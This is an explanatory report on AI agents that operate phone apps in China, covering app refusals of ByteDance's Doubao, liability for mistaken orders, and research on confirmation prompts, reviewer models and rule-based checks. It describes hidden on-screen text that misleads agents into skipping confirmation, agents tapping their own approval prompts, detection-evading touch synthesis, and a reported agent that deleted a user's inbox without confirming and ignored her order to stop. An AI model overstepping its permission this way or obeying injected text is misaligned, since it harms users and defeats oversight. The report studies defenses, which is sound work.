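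World Journal's *騰訊、字節交火…馬化騰稱旗幟鮮明反對豆包手機操作模式* reports that Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told staff in January 2026 that recording users' screens and sending the pictures to the cloud was extremely unsafe and irresponsible. The Doubao team replied that it encrypts the data in transit, and repeated its promise not to store the data or train on it. Ma runs a competitor, but the weakness he described is real, since the screenshots contain much more than a task needs.

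The list of refusals doesn't include reasons, but apps seem to have refused for both security and commercial reasons. Banks have little advertising to protect and a lot of money to lose, so security probably explains most of their refusals. DeepSeek and Kimi hold no bank balances, but they compete with Doubao for users. WeChat and Taobao have both payments to secure and a business to defend. By 萬's count, apps linked to Tencent and Alibaba made up 89 of the 155, or 57.4%, which is hard to explain by security alone.

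Some Chinese legal experts would also treat assistants as gatekeepers under competition law. Doubao, for instance, might not be allowed to steer shoppers toward the store on Douyin, ByteDance's video app. That would address one of Taobao's concerns without letting it block agents.

### Opening a side door

The companies that refuse Doubao's taps have begun to give assistants access through structured interfaces, which use function calls or messages between one company's agent and another's. In June 2026, WeChat and several phone makers introduced such a link, according to UDN's *大陸 AI 代理手機躍產業新戰場* (2026). A user can ask the phone's voice assistant to message a friend, and the assistant passes the request to WeChat. Tencent also began testing AI access to mini-programs, the small apps that run inside WeChat.

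| Interface | Who takes part | What an assistant can do through it |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat's link to phone assistants | Tencent, Honor and other phone makers | Send a message to a named friend |
| WeChat's mini-program access | Tencent; early testers include JD.com, Meituan, KFC, Didi and Ctrip | Use services inside WeChat |
| Alibaba's Qwen assistant | Alibaba's own apps, including Taobao, Alipay and the map app Amap | Compare prices, book hotels, order food |
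| STEPX Neo, from the AI company StepFun | Nearly 100 companies, including Alipay and the travel agency Ctrip | Buy tickets, arrange travel, use local services |

The details of Tencent's test come from UDN's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*, and those of Qwen and STEPX Neo from UDN's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」*.

Alipay refuses Doubao but has an agreement with StepFun, another outside AI company, so it evidently doesn't object to every outside assistant. Alipay can decide what StepFun's assistant may request and cut it off if something goes wrong, but it had no such control over Doubao's taps. A security team would want that control, and so would a company that hopes to charge for access or keep its strongest competitor out, so we can't tell from the agreement which motive matters more. Qwen's interfaces mostly connect one company's apps, so they provide little evidence of openness to outside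 assistants.

The interfaces are safer for users but more limited. An assistant that can only send a message to a named friend can't scroll through old conversations, although it can still pick the wrong friend. Industry insiders quoted by UDN expect food delivery, taxis and tickets to open up gradually, while WeChat's contacts, Alipay's payments and bank accounts let assistants do little more than view information. A small tea shop may have no interface, so its customers still have to choose between an agent that taps the screen and no agent.

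### Telling an agent from a person

App developers have legitimate reasons to want to know whether a person or an agent is tapping. A bank can ask for extra verification before an agent makes a transfer. A shop that gives people points for watching its offers doesn't want to give them to software. In a competitive game, using an agent that never tires is a kind of cheating that puts the other players at a disadvantage.

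But guessing from a phone's behavior can hurt innocent people. In September 2026, players using the NaviX Ultra reported warnings and forced log-outs from Honor of Kings. World Journal's *搭載豆包手機助手 NaviX Ultra玩「王者榮耀」遭無預警封號 官方致歉* describes a reporter who was banned for one minute for using a "third-party" aid, although the phone's screen-operating feature was off. ByteDance said its assistant had done nothing in the game. Tencent's customer service had received many similar complaints but couldn't fully explain how the detection worked, and the cause was still unconfirmed in mid-October. A bank that made the same mistake could lock a customer out of their money.

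Detection can also miss real agents. *ActReal* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defeated systems that try to recognize machine-made touches, but it did not target banking or payment apps, which also rely on other safeguards.

Having agents identify themselves would be more reliable. On the day the Nubia M153 went on sale, a Chinese industry body for cloud computing standards published guidelines stating that agents must not imitate users to get past another app's checks. The guidelines point toward "dual authorization", in which the user and the app must both agree before an agent acts. Lv and colleagues note that this system will take time to build.

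An agent's maker has a reason to resist having it identify itself, since an agent that does so is easy to block. Doubao's refusal list shows how quickly that can happen. Without some duty on large apps to admit agents on fair terms, agents that identify themselves would be worse off than those that pass for people.

Function calls solve part of this problem because an app can distinguish them from the user's taps, even if, as in newer versions of Android, it isn't told which assistant made the call. The app could then refuse an order above a certain price or hold it until the customer confirms.

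### Who answers for the wrong order?

Companies that make agents generally put the risk on the user. Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and its terms of service make users responsible for what it does. Google takes the same position on Gemini's screen automation. Under terms like these, the employee with the non-refundable Airbnb stay would have to rely on the host to agree to a refund. But these terms are between the user and the agent's maker, so they don't settle what a bank or shop owes its customer, and a court or regulator might not enforce them in full.

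Lianhe Zaobao reports that China lacked mature rules for dividing losses between banks, users and technology companies when ByteDance restricted financial apps in October 2026. 최 (2026), in *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동*, notes that the phone maker might also have to pay, and that a mistaken transfer or share trade is hard to reverse. A Chinese financial technology alliance has published recommendations for agents in finance, but these are guidance for the industry.

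There is a case for making the user, the agent's maker or the bank bear the loss when an agent presses the wrong button. The user chose the agent, gave it the task and benefits from the convenience. Only the maker can find out why the agent made the mistake and stop it from happening again, which is a good reason to make the maker bear at least some of the loss. The bank has the weakest connection to the mistake, since it carried out what looked like a normal instruction from a customer's phone.

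The dispute over whether agents may access apps also affects this question. Sacks describes two positions. One is that an agent needs permission from each app, under criteria that the companies negotiate. The other is that the phone and the data belong to the user, so the user's instruction is enough. A similar argument reached a US court in November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its browser agent shopped for users in breach of Amazon's terms. Perplexity called Amazon a bully and said users have a right to use AI tools independently. The lawsuit is about an agent's access to a shop and does not address who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing.

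Still, an agent's maker can't easily argue that the agent may enter any app because its taps are the user's, then deny that those taps bind the user when the agent makes a mistake. A shop can reply that the user placed the order and must pay for it. If the agent is instead a separate party whose mistakes don't bind the user, the shop has a better claim to decide whether to deal with it.

Whatever the rule, someone has to prove whether the user or the agent acted. A bank's records of a mistaken transfer may show only the customer's phone, the customer's account and a tap on "Confirm". Customers would struggle to prove that the agent did it, and some could falsely blame the agent for purchases they regret. A record of the agent's actions would help, and UDN reports that Alibaba's Qwen keeps a complete log of each task. The 24-hour log that Google has promised for Android would be of little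 use, because the entry would be gone by the time most people found an $888 charge on their card statement.

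## Do confirmations and other checks on actions contain the harm?

Stopping an agent from placing a wrong order is easier than settling afterwards who should pay for it. The user can watch the agent, approve its sensitive steps, or take over to enter a password or make a payment. A second AI model can also review each step, or software can enforce fixed rules that the agent's model can't override. These checks get stronger roughly in that order, because they depend less and less on the user's attention and on an agent that may already be making a mistake.

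### Watching the agent

Google tells users that monitoring is the most important protection while Gemini operates their apps. According to the same help page, Gemini works in the background, even after the user closes the chat. A notification that the user can't dismiss shows that Gemini is running, but the user has to open the progress view to notice that Gemini has picked the wrong branch of the tea shop.

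*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising a screen-driven agent were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

Small mistakes are harder to catch. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a computer agent's step-by-step record missed small errors that had large effects. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often don't realize their attention has lapsed. Telling people to be watchful therefore probably achieves less than Google's advice assumes.

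### Asking first and handing over

Gemini's other safeguards involve the user only at certain points, or not at all:

- It asks for confirmation before actions such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address.
- It pauses and asks the user to take control to enter a password or payment details, complete a transaction, sign in, or create an account.
- It refuses some requests that could be harmful or that fall outside the feature's purpose.

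Google says only that Gemini "aims to" ask and "may" pause. It says in its security commitments that Gemini is designed to require confirmation before a purchase, but its help page lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make. Google also warns more generally that the safeguards don't guarantee protection.

Taking over the final step is safer than confirming it, because a confirmation request may show only the agent's description of what it is about to do. A user who takes over to press "Place order" sees the app's own checkout page, but has to come back to the phone before the order can go through.

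### Why the question may never appear

A confirmation request is useful only if something triggers it. Often the trigger is the model classifying a step as sensitive, based on what is on the screen. Zhang and colleagues, whose malicious app showed agents text that people couldn't see, point out that such text can make an attacker's action look routine. Suppose the tea page contains hidden text saying that the "Pay" button only displays the total. If this text misleads the model, the agent may press the button without asking the user.

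Telling the model to be careful doesn't remove this weakness. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Such instructions can also make an agent too cautious. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* tested a prompt that made agents work out whether a task strictly required a permission before granting it. The prompt nearly eliminated risky approvals, but the agents granted far fewer of the permissions they needed.

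Zhang and colleagues recommend triggering confirmation by what the action does, rather than by how the model interprets the screen. This is fairly easy with function calls. A request to place an order names the action and can include the price, so software can ask the user to confirm every time, regardless of the model's interpretation. With a tap, the software has to find out separately, most reliably from the app itself, that the button spends money.

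### Do people read the prompts?

Even a prompt that always appears can fail, because people get used to approving prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test, done with coding agents, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt that had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

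Anthropic was making the case for its automated reviewer, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but the gap is very large. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably for safe commands.

Users object more often to larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This difference suggests that they would read a single summary of the whole tea order more carefully than a question about each tap, though plans may simply contain more to disagree with.

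Confirmation prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking first, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

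Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on automated review. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

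The people who set their own rules saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average, compared with 18) but had the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who judged every action. They had mostly chosen "ask", and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

Fatigue doesn't explain this well, since the group with fewer prompts did worse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, may have played a part. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists automation bias among the obstacles to supervising agents. A setting such as "Ask every time" can feel cautious but stop few harmful actions.

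### A second model as reviewer

A second model can check every step without getting tired. It receives the user's request, the current screen and the proposed action, then allows or blocks the action. Because it reads the same screen as the agent, the same hidden text might mislead both.

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined fixed rules with a reviewing model. The rules checked for changes to system files and for sensitive text such as passwords and card numbers, while the model judged whether the agent's behavior made sense in context. The system raised an alarm if either check found a problem. The researchers tested it on MobileRisk, their collection of 204 recorded phone tasks, half of them unsafe.

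The best version of OS-Sentinel, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified 71.7% of the recordings correctly. The same model without the rules classified 60.2% correctly, and an older set of rules without a model got 54.5%, barely better than guessing. OS-Sentinel was also poor at finding the first unsafe step, which it would need to do to stop the harm in time. It scored 31.4 out of 100 on a measure that gave partial credit for near misses.

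Two systems used the same recordings. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict what an action will lead to and then judge whether that outcome is safe. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave each action a risk score. If the score is too high, a second model decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider, or abort.

| Check | Unsafe recordings caught | Safe recordings wrongly flagged |
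|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 56.9% | 41.2% |
| OS-Sentinel | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| SeerGuard | 79.4% | 40.2% |
| CORA | 76.5% | 53.9% |

The first three rows are from SeerGuard's tests, and their false-alarm rates are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper. OS-Sentinel ran on a smaller model in those tests than it did for its own best result.

Sun and colleagues accept extra false alarms because a false alarm only pauses the task, while a missed danger may be irreversible. That makes sense for a single alarm, but if a reviewer flagged half of all harmless tasks, people would soon start approving everything.

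MobileRisk probably exaggerates the problem, because half of its safe recordings are corrected versions of unsafe ones. CORA's rate of unnecessary interventions was only 0.42% on a separate set of 150 ordinary tasks. On a set of 150 harmful tasks, its rate was 19%, compared with 46% for simple rule-based triggers.

**A budget for harm.** CORA lets the user choose how much risk to accept. It sets its cutoff using examples whose outcomes are known, and picks the highest cutoff that satisfies this condition:

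(harmful actions let through + 1) ÷ (number of examples + 1) ≤ risk budget

With 1,075 examples and a budget of 5%, the cutoff could let through at most 52 harmful actions. The guarantee holds only if later actions resemble the examples, and an attacker will try to cause actions that don't. The budget also applies to each action rather than each task, so at 1%, an agent that took 100 actions a day could take a harmful one every day and stay within the budget.

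CORA handled 79.8% of the harmful tasks correctly, compared with 44.4% for the agent AutoGLM on its own. But the rate of harmful actions was slightly higher with CORA (4.37%) than without it (3.58%).

In Yu and colleagues' test on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks, SeerGuard prevented more harm but also blocked many ordinary tasks. The completion rates below, calculated from the paper's combined scores, suggest a greater loss of usability than the minimal one the paper describes.

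| Agent's model | High-risk tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% |

### Newer reviewers

The most recent results are much better. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) built a test from 210 harmful recordings, each paired with a harmless one in which the user had authorized the same operation.

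| Reviewer | Harmful steps blocked | Harmless recordings interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 7.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87.2% | 8.1% |
| MobileGrail (2 billion parameters) | 76.2% | 15.7% |
| OS-Sentinel, using Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 57.1% |

The test counts blocks at the step that causes the harm, which puts OS-Sentinel at a disadvantage because it looks for earlier signs of risk. Gemini and Kimi, when used on their own, also had detailed instructions about the risky actions in particular apps, which a reviewer in everyday use might not have.

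MobileGrail keeps a running record of what the user has authorized, because the same tap on "Send" can be right or wrong depending on a name or number that appeared many screens earlier. In a test of 35 pairs of identical actions, with one action in each pair authorized and the other not, a version of the reviewer with the full record judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs. A version without the authorization record did so in only seven.

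The researchers also used MobileGrail to guard an agent on the 110 tasks of GhostEI-Bench, which include deceptive overlays and messages. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to three. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58, because the reviewer tells the agent what it must not do and lets it continue. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because attacks that the reviewer interrupts midway count as partial successes. A better model may help at least as much as a reviewer. Without a reviewer, GPT-6-Luna completed 67 tasks, and two attacks against it fully succeeded.

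MobileGrail can run on a phone, so the screenshots don't have to go to another company for review. It takes a median of 4.7 seconds per step on a recent high-end phone chip, which would add about a minute to a 12-step tea order. Gemini 3.8 Flash takes 5.1 seconds, and every screenshot has to be sent to it.

### Rules that don't depend on the agent

Fixed rules work much better when they have reliable information about what a tap will do. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *VeriSafe Agent*, get this information from the app. A language model first translates the user's request into conditions. For the tea order, they might look like this:

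drink = jasmine AND size = large AND collection = pickup → place order

When the agent is about to press the order button, code inside the app reports what the press would do. Ordinary software then compares this with the conditions, so hidden text on the screen can't change the result.

The test covered 300 requests in 18 apps, half of them altered so that the agent's actions no longer matched. The best version of the check missed one of the 150 mismatches and wrongly objected to four of the 150 correct runs. Its explanations of which conditions remained unmet also helped the agent complete 23 of 25 difficult tasks, up from 10.

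These figures come from a favorable setup. The researchers added the information about each app by hand, and the best version started with a prepared list of likely conditions. They also tested mismatched instructions rather than deliberate attacks.

VeriSafe Agent also relies on the agent to mark which actions are critical. If the agent fails to mark a payment, VeriSafe Agent only warns it, and lets the payment through if the agent tries again. An attacker who makes the payment look routine could get around the check. The app would avoid this by marking its own order button as critical.

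*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) puts the rules in a shared checkpoint outside the agent, which applies the same policies to taps and function calls just before they take effect. The checkpoint made the right decision in 94% of the controlled test cases that its policies covered, but someone still has to write a policy for every danger that matters.

### Which checks can an outside agent build?

A third-party agent can provide a version of every check, but several work properly only with help from the operating system or the app.

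| Check | What a third-party agent can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Show its steps and offer a stop button | Nothing essential |
| Confirmation | Ask when its model or its own rules flag a step | A system prompt that other apps can't cover and the agent can't press |
| Take-over | Stop at passwords and payments | A trustworthy sign that the page is genuine |
| Reviewing model | Check each step on the phone or in the cloud | Nothing essential, though system records help |
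| Fixed rules | Keep a list of expected apps and check which one is in front | The app's report of what a button does, and enforcement by the system |

OS-Sentinel's rules need records of changes to the system. Sun and colleagues say that an ordinary Android app can get these records with the user's permission, but that iOS is less open.

An agent's own rules restrict it only while its program works as intended. An agent with ADB or accessibility access could still tap "Yes" on its own confirmation request. Showing the request on a separate device would help. Android's Computer Control framework goes further by limiting the session to chosen apps, but it doesn't distinguish the buttons that spend money from the others in those apps.

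Google says it is building new safeguards into Android to protect against prompt injection when Gemini acts on a user's behalf. A bank's or tea shop's app can also require a fingerprint before every payment. This stops an agent from completing the purchase alone, even if it has high privileges or its model has been misled. The customer still has to check the amount before touching the sensor.
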